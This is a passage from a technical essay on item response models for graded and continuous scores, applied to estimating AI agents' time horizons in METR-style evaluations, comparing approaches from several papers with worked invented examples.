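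Kwa and colleagues avoided item response theory partly for this reason. They had far fewer agents than tasks, so fitting a slope for each agent took fewer parameters than fitting one for each task. They also note that when task difficulty is estimated from agents' results, one agent's ability estimate can depend on how the other agents performed. Basing difficulty on human times removes that dependence. The graded horizon model keeps this advantage as long as the human time for every grade is measured rather than estimated from agents' results.

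The last row of the table is a compromise. Muraki, in *Fitting a Polytomous Item Response Model to Likert-Type Data*, simplified Samejima's model in 1990 by splitting each threshold into a location for the item and a set of distances between grades. In a time horizon fit, this would mean

$$t_k = r_k\,t$$

where $t$ is the human time for the top grade and the ratios $r_k$ are shared by all tasks. In the example, the ratios for grades 0.25, 0.75 and 1 are 1/8, 1/2 and 1. METR would need only one human time per task, plus two ratios that it could measure on a small sample of tasks.

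A shared ratio may be realistic for similar issues from one repository, but it is harder to defend for a whole suite. A person fixing an obscure bug may spend most of the time finding the cause and then go from 0 to 1 within minutes, while someone optimizing a program improves it gradually. If the shared ratio for 0.25 is 1/8 but the bug's true ratio is 7/8, the model treats a partial fix as taking one-seventh of its actual time. Agents that earn a 0.25 on that bug then get too little credit.

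### Applications to AI data

No published time horizon appears to use a graded response or partial credit model, but researchers have applied both to other data involving language models. The study closest to METR's problem is *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. In it, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) fitted a graded response model to the ratings that seven language models gave to summaries, conversations and images on scales of 2 to 11 levels.

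In Choi and colleagues' version, the text or image being judged takes the place of the test-taker, and its unknown quality the place of ability. Each judge rated every text or image with an original prompt and three altered ones, which contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each prompt has its own slope and thresholds, but the quality of a text or image stays the same across prompts. This separates changes in the judge's strictness from real differences in quality. Choi and colleagues rejected the partial credit model because it gives all prompts the same slope, an objection that would not apply to Muraki's generalized version.

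Choi and colleagues also had to deal with unused grades. If a judge asked for ratings from 1 to 5 never gives a 1 or a 2, the data contain no information about the two lowest thresholds, and the fitted model has two thresholds instead of four. Comparing that judge's thresholds with another's is then misleading, so Choi and colleagues compare the estimated qualities instead. Muraki had the same problem with one math question, on which no student received the fifth of six grades, and treated the question as having five grades.

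METR could borrow the idea of separate thresholds for its reviewers. Adding a term $c_r$ for the strictness of reviewer $r$ gives

$$P(\text{grade} \ge k) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\log h - \log t_k) - c_r\bigr)$$

Two reviewers whose grades correlate at 90% but who differ in strictness would then no longer lead to different horizon estimates for the same agent. To estimate $c_r$, several reviewers must grade some of the same solutions, and METR would have to decide which reviewer's standard counts as zero.

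Other researchers use these models for questionnaires and exams. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) fits a graded response model with five traits to language models' answers on a seven-point scale. *SMART* (Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses the generalized partial credit model to predict how difficult reading questions will be. It trains a language model to imitate students of a given ability, scores the simulated answers as 0, 1 or 2, and estimates the difficulties from those scores. Its real data are about 85,000 answers by 63,000 students to only 49 questions, whereas METR has a small number of agents attempting hundreds of tasks.

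Researchers may use binary outcomes even when graded data are available, to limit the number of parameters. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), language models assign one of five labels to students' answers. The analysis records only whether each label is correct, and gives all answers the same slope because separate slopes would add too many parameters. A model therefore gets no more credit for choosing a label close to the right one than for choosing the opposite label.

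## Language model benchmarks with continuous scores: item response models without a pass mark

Many language model benchmarks score answers on a scale too fine to reduce to a few ordered grades. A translation's score, for instance, may measure how much of its wording also appears in a reference translation. Item response theory began with right and wrong answers, so researchers who apply it to these benchmarks can either convert the scores to pass or fail or replace the item response model's distribution of passes and failures with a distribution of continuous scores.

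### A cut that preserves the average score

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, took the first option. They wanted to estimate a language model's average score on a whole benchmark from about 100 of its questions, and their average error was about two percentage points. Their item response model needs right or wrong answers, but some of their benchmarks give scores between 0 and 1. For each dataset, they therefore choose a cut $c$ such that

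$$\sum Y \approx \sum \mathbf{1}[Y \ge c]$$

where $Y$ is one model's score on one question, and the sums cover all the questions and all the models used to fit the item response model. The number of passes is then about equal to the total of the graded scores. An invented example has two models and five questions:

| | Scores | Mean score | Pass rate at a cut of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
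| Model B | 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Both | | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ten scores add up to 5, so five of them must pass, and a cutoff of 0.5 achieves this. The rule preserves the overall average of 0.5 but not each model's average, and the gap between the models triples from 0.2 to 0.6.

The cut also depends on which models the researchers include. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, their mean is 0.25, so the top quarter must pass and the cut is 0.375. If better models' scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, their mean is 0.75, so the top three quarters must pass and the cut is 0.625. An answer that scores 0.5 passes in the first case and fails in the second.

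METR's pass marks don't have this problem, because they depend on human performance and stay the same when AI models improve. They also correspond to a human time, whereas nobody has measured how long a person needs to reach a cut chosen to balance two sums. Preserving the average makes sense for Maia Polo and colleagues because they want to estimate the average. In a time horizon fit, preserving the average would make the number of passes depend on how much partial credit agents earn, which is also the main drawback of continuous scoring.

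### A normal distribution with changing noise

Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, fit continuous scores directly. Their goal is to rank language models after testing each one on only a few items. They assume that the score $y$ of a model with ability $\theta$ on an item of difficulty $b$ follows a normal distribution:

$$y \sim N\bigl(\mu,\; k\,\mu(1-\mu)\bigr), \qquad \mu = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

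The expected score $\mu$ follows the same logistic curve as the probability of success in a pass-or-fail model. The variance of the scores is $k\mu(1-\mu)$, which is largest at $\mu = 0.5$ and shrinks toward zero at both ends of the scale. A pass-or-fail result has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, so the noise parameter $k$ is the ratio of the two variances. On these benchmarks, $k$ is typically about 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.16 at an expected score of 0.5, compared with 0.5 for a pass-or-fail result.

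After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused item that provides the most information about it. Balkır and colleagues calculate this information as

$$I = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{k}$$

The best item therefore has an expected score near 0.5, which for an agent would be a task with a human time near its estimated horizon. (The exact formula has a second term, but dropping it doesn't change which item is selected next if $k$ is below 0.5.) With $k = 0.1$, one continuous score gives as much information as ten pass-or-fail results with the same expected value. But an agent that always scores either 0 or 1 has $k = 1$, so grading its runs on a scale adds no information.

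Balkır and colleagues tested 21 language models on five datasets, with nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. In each of five rounds, they held out four models, estimated the item difficulties and $k$ from the other 17, and ranked the four using about 20 items per model. They compared this adaptive method with using the same number of random items or a fixed set of the items that had best separated the other 17 models. The table gives Kendall correlations with the ranking on the full dataset, for five of the nine combinations and on average.

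| Dataset and scoring method | Standard deviation at an expected score of 0.5 | Adaptive | Random items | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical summaries, word overlap | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Government report summaries, word overlap | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Answers to misleading questions, graded by a language model | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Turkish–English translation, word overlap | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
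| Detection of personal data, accuracy | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Average of all nine | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

On average, the adaptive method put about 87% of pairs in the right order, compared with 86% for the fixed set and 81% for random items. The adaptive method and the fixed set each did best on four of the nine combinations. But when Balkır and colleagues estimated the difficulties from OpenAI, Google and Meta models and then ranked models from three other developers, the fixed set's average correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the adaptive method.

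The adaptive method used only 2% of the items in a full evaluation, but estimating the difficulties first took as much testing as 68 full evaluations of a single model. When the method ordered a pair of models with at least 95% confidence, the order was correct 99% of the time. However, it classified 51% of pairs as too close to call, about twice as many as were tied on the full datasets.

None of the three methods binarizes the scores, so these results don't show how much accuracy a pass mark would lose. They do show that a ranking can be good even when the method describes the noise poorly. The scores often don't have the variance that the formula assumes. On the biomedical summaries scored by word overlap, where the ranking was best, the formula predicts the variance at different score levels much worse than a constant would. A ranking doesn't even require a distribution. *EIP* (Zhang,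 Hu and colleagues, 2026) ranks models using partial-credit scores without one.

A time horizon based on passes is more sensitive to the spread of scores, because the analyst has to convert expected scores into pass rates. If an agent's expected score is 0.7 and the pass mark is 0.9, the pass rate is 9% with a standard deviation of 0.15 and 25% with a standard deviation of 0.30.

The normal distribution also includes impossible scores above 1, and their share grows as the expected score $\mu$ approaches 1. With $k = 0.1$, the share is 0.1% at an expected score of 0.5, 15% at 0.9 and 38% at 0.99. Balkır and colleagues argue that the shrinking variance limits this problem near the ends of the scale, but the standard deviation shrinks more slowly than the distance from $\mu$ to 1.

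### Distributions that stay between 0 and 1

Older item response models avoid impossible scores. Samejima extended the graded response model to infinitely many grades in 1973. As Li and Shin (2025) explain in *An Extended Two-Parameter Logistic Item Response Model to Handle Continuous Responses*, the resulting model assumes that the log-odds of the score are normally distributed. With human time as difficulty, a simple version is

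$$\log\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta(\log h - \log t) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, s^2)$$

The agent's median score is 0.5 when $t = h$. The model gives a pass rate for any mark, but it makes a strong assumption about how hard different marks are to reach. With a slope of 0.87, reaching 0.9 on a task is as hard as reaching 0.5 on a task 12.5 times as long. This assumption suits gradual optimization better than bug fixing, as does assuming a shared ratio between the human times for different grades.

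Noel and Dauvier used the beta distribution in 2007. It covers the range between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, which determine where the scores cluster and how tightly. In the version that Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019) give in *β³-IRT*, the equivalent for time horizons would be

$$y \sim \text{Beta}(m,\, 1/m), \qquad m = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta/2}$$

The expected score is then $m^2/(m^2+1)$, which equals METR's logistic curve. At the horizon, $m = 1$, so every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An agent that always scores close to 0.5 on tasks of that length would not fit this model.

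Li and Shin solve this by adding a precision parameter $\phi$ that sets how tightly scores cluster around the logistic curve. A beta distribution with mean $\mu$ and precision $\phi$ has variance $\mu(1-\mu)/(\phi+1)$. Balkır and colleagues assume the same variance, with $k = 1/(\phi+1)$, but the beta distribution produces no scores outside the scale. Li and Shin designed their model for tests that combine multiple-choice questions with programming tasks graded by percentage, a mixture much like METR's.

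Chen and colleagues put both ability and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. On student answers from 33 online courses, their model predicted held-out results better than a strengthened version of Noel and Dauvier's in every course. They attribute this to the greater variety of curves their model can produce. However, their formula for the expected response can be rewritten as

$$\sigma\bigl(a\,(\operatorname{logit}\theta - \operatorname{logit}\delta)\bigr)$$

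where $\delta$ is the difficulty and $a$ the slope. This is the rival model's curve with ability and difficulty on a different scale, so both models can make exactly the same predictions. The gap must come from how Chen and colleagues fitted them. On most courses, the rival did worse than a constant prediction of 50% would have done, which suggests a poor fit. The comparison also says little about beta-distributed noise, because Chen and colleagues trained both models only on the accuracy of their expected responses.

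### The continuous Bernoulli distribution

Another option keeps the formula for passes and failures but applies it to graded scores. For a score $y$, it gives $\lambda^y(1-\lambda)^{1-y}$. With $y$ equal to 0 or 1, this is the probability of a failure or a pass. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, however, it does not integrate to 1, so it is not a probability density. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham, in *The continuous Bernoulli* (2019), add the missing constant:

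$$p(y) = C(\lambda)\,\lambda^y(1-\lambda)^{1-y}, \qquad C(\lambda) = \frac{\log\lambda - \log(1-\lambda)}{2\lambda - 1}$$

with $C(1/2) = 2$. The constant changes the meaning of $\lambda$, which is no longer the expected score except at 0.5. For $\lambda = 0.9$ the expected score is only 0.67, and an expected score of 0.9 requires $\lambda = 0.99995$. If an analyst fitted this distribution with $\lambda$ as the success curve, the agent's expected score at its "80% horizon" would be 0.61.

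Scarlatos and colleagues model 10,834 student solutions to Java problems, each scored by the share of tests it passed. They call their model "continuous Bernoulli", but their printed formula omits that distribution's normalizing constant, so maximizing the formula gives the same estimates as fractional logistic regression.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, deliberately leave out the constant and call the result a working criterion rather than a density. They combine data on whether a model answered each multiple-choice question correctly with the probability it assigned to the correct answer. Their method assumes that both have the same expected value for a given ability and question. METR's data would generally violate this assumption, because an agent's mean graded score on a task can be far from its pass rate.

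### Runs that score exactly 0 or 1

Most of these distributions fit agent scores poorly because so many runs score exactly 0 or 1. In METR's pull request experiment, at least 80 of the 107 runs received a 0. A continuous distribution gives every exact value a probability of zero. Samejima's model can't use a score of 0 because the log-odds of 0 are infinite.

Analysts sometimes replace 0 with a small number, but the result depends on the number they choose. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 in seven runs of an eight-hour task and 0 in the eighth. The first seven runs alone would give a horizon of eight hours. With all eight runs and a slope of 0.87, averaging the log-odds gives a horizon of 3.0 hours if the analyst replaces 0 with 0.001, and 2.1 hours with 0.0001.

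Molenaar, Cúri and Bazán proposed models in 2022 that give scores of 0 and 1 their own probabilities. A graded response model with three grades predicts whether a score is 0, 1 or in between, and a continuous distribution describes the scores in between. Zopluoglu and Lockwood (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Item Response Theory Models for Mixed Discrete-Continuous Responses*, applied these models to 1.8 million answers from an English test in which people type a sentence they hear. Of these answers, 47% were perfect and 0.03% scored 0.

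A version for time horizons could use the times humans need on each graded task to make any measurable progress ($t_0$), reach half credit ($t_m$), and reach the full score ($t_1$).

$$P(y > 0) = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\log h - \log t_0)\bigr), \qquad P(y = 1) = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\log h - \log t_1)\bigr)$$

$$\text{if } 0 < y < 1: \quad y \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(\mu\phi,\,(1-\mu)\phi\bigr), \qquad \mu = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\log h - \log t_m)\bigr)$$

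In an invented example, the agent has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, and the three tasks take humans one, two and eight hours.

| Score | Chance | Average score in this group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 47% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 |
| All runs | 100% | 0.43 |

With $\phi = 4$, about 10% of the partial scores are above 0.8, so the pass rate at a mark of 0.8 is 25%. The horizon keeps its usual meaning, since the agent has a 50% chance of a full score on tasks where $t_1$ is two hours. The same model can include pass-or-fail tasks, which need only $t_1$. Continuous scoring would instead convert the mean of 0.43 into a horizon of 6.1 hours.

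Zopluoglu and Lockwood compared three distributions for the partial scores. Relative to predicting the average score, the beta model reduced squared error on held-out answers by 14.4%, the model based on Samejima's by 11.4%, and the simplex model by 6.8%. When they added test-takers' writing and speaking scores, the ability estimates from all three models were almost perfectly correlated. The choice of distribution may therefore matter less than treating scores of 0 and 1 separately.

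Even that treatment is not always necessary. Li and Shin point out that a plain beta distribution can produce so many scores close to 0 and 1 that the data look inflated at those values. The scoring scale can also produce many scores of exactly 1. If METR capped RE-Bench scores at 1, for example, every result better than the reference solution would become exactly 1.

In the sketch above, as in METR's success curve, a few failures on very short tasks could distort the fit. To address this in its March 2026 analysis of pass-or-fail results, METR tried multiplying the predicted chance of success by 0.995. In the sketch, the same factor could multiply both $P(y > 0)$ and $P(y = 1)$.

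### Predicting the same held-out passes

An analyst can't choose between a graded and a binarized model by comparing their likelihoods. The likelihood of a pass or fail is a probability, which is at most 1, while the likelihood of a continuous score is a density, which can be higher. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the density at the mean is about 8, and its logarithm is 2.1. If the analyst records the same scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the log-likelihood falls by 4.6 per run, even though the predictions are equally good.

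Both models can instead predict the same held-out passes. The analyst removes some tasks, fits one model to the remaining graded scores and the other to the remaining passes and failures, and uses each to predict the chance of a pass on the removed tasks. For the graded model, the analyst calculates this chance from the predicted distribution of scores, as the probability of reaching METR's pass mark. Fractional logistic regression predicts only a mean score, so it would also need an assumption about how scores vary.

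METR's March analysis and the October 2026 reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian provide templates for such a test, but both use pass-or-fail outcomes, so neither has tested a graded model.

| | METR, March 2026 | Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome to predict | Share of runs passed on each task | Pass or fail in each run |
| Held-out data | One agent's runs on one task family at a time | About a fifth of the 79 task families at a time, for all 26 AIs |
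| Measures of error | Squared error and log-likelihood | Four measures, each with three ways of weighting tasks |

The two schemes hold out different data, which would matter for a graded model. METR's scheme keeps other agents' results on the held-out tasks. A model that estimates task difficulty from agents' results could use them, and might predict well even if human time were a poor measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's scheme removes those results too, so the predictions must rely on human time. This makes their scheme the better template for a time horizon, which assumes that human time predicts difficulty.

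Nguyen and Fithian tested two models of their own against METR's curve with a shared slope. One lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time, and the other also allows for differences between tasks of the same length. Both did better than METR's curve on all 12 combinations of error measure and weighting. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the results were too uncertain to rule out no difference. The second model uses a beta distribution to describe how an AI's chance of passing varies between tasks, not to describe graded scores.

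Two of their error measures test the horizon directly. For a 50% horizon, a run adds 0.5 to the error if it fails on a task shorter than the horizon or passes on a longer one. For an 80% horizon, a failure on a shorter task adds 0.8 and a pass on a longer task adds 0.2. (Nguyen and Fithian average each measure over a narrow range of success levels to reduce noise.)

This measure could help settle whether METR's refit with continuous scores gave a better estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, which rose from about one hour to nearly two. The two estimates differ only on tasks that take people between one and two hours. When all tasks have equal weight and holding some out barely changes the estimates, the longer horizon has the smaller error only if the agent passes more than half of its runs on these one-to-two-hour tasks. METR's original suite had few tasks of that length, so a useful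 test would have to combine many agents.
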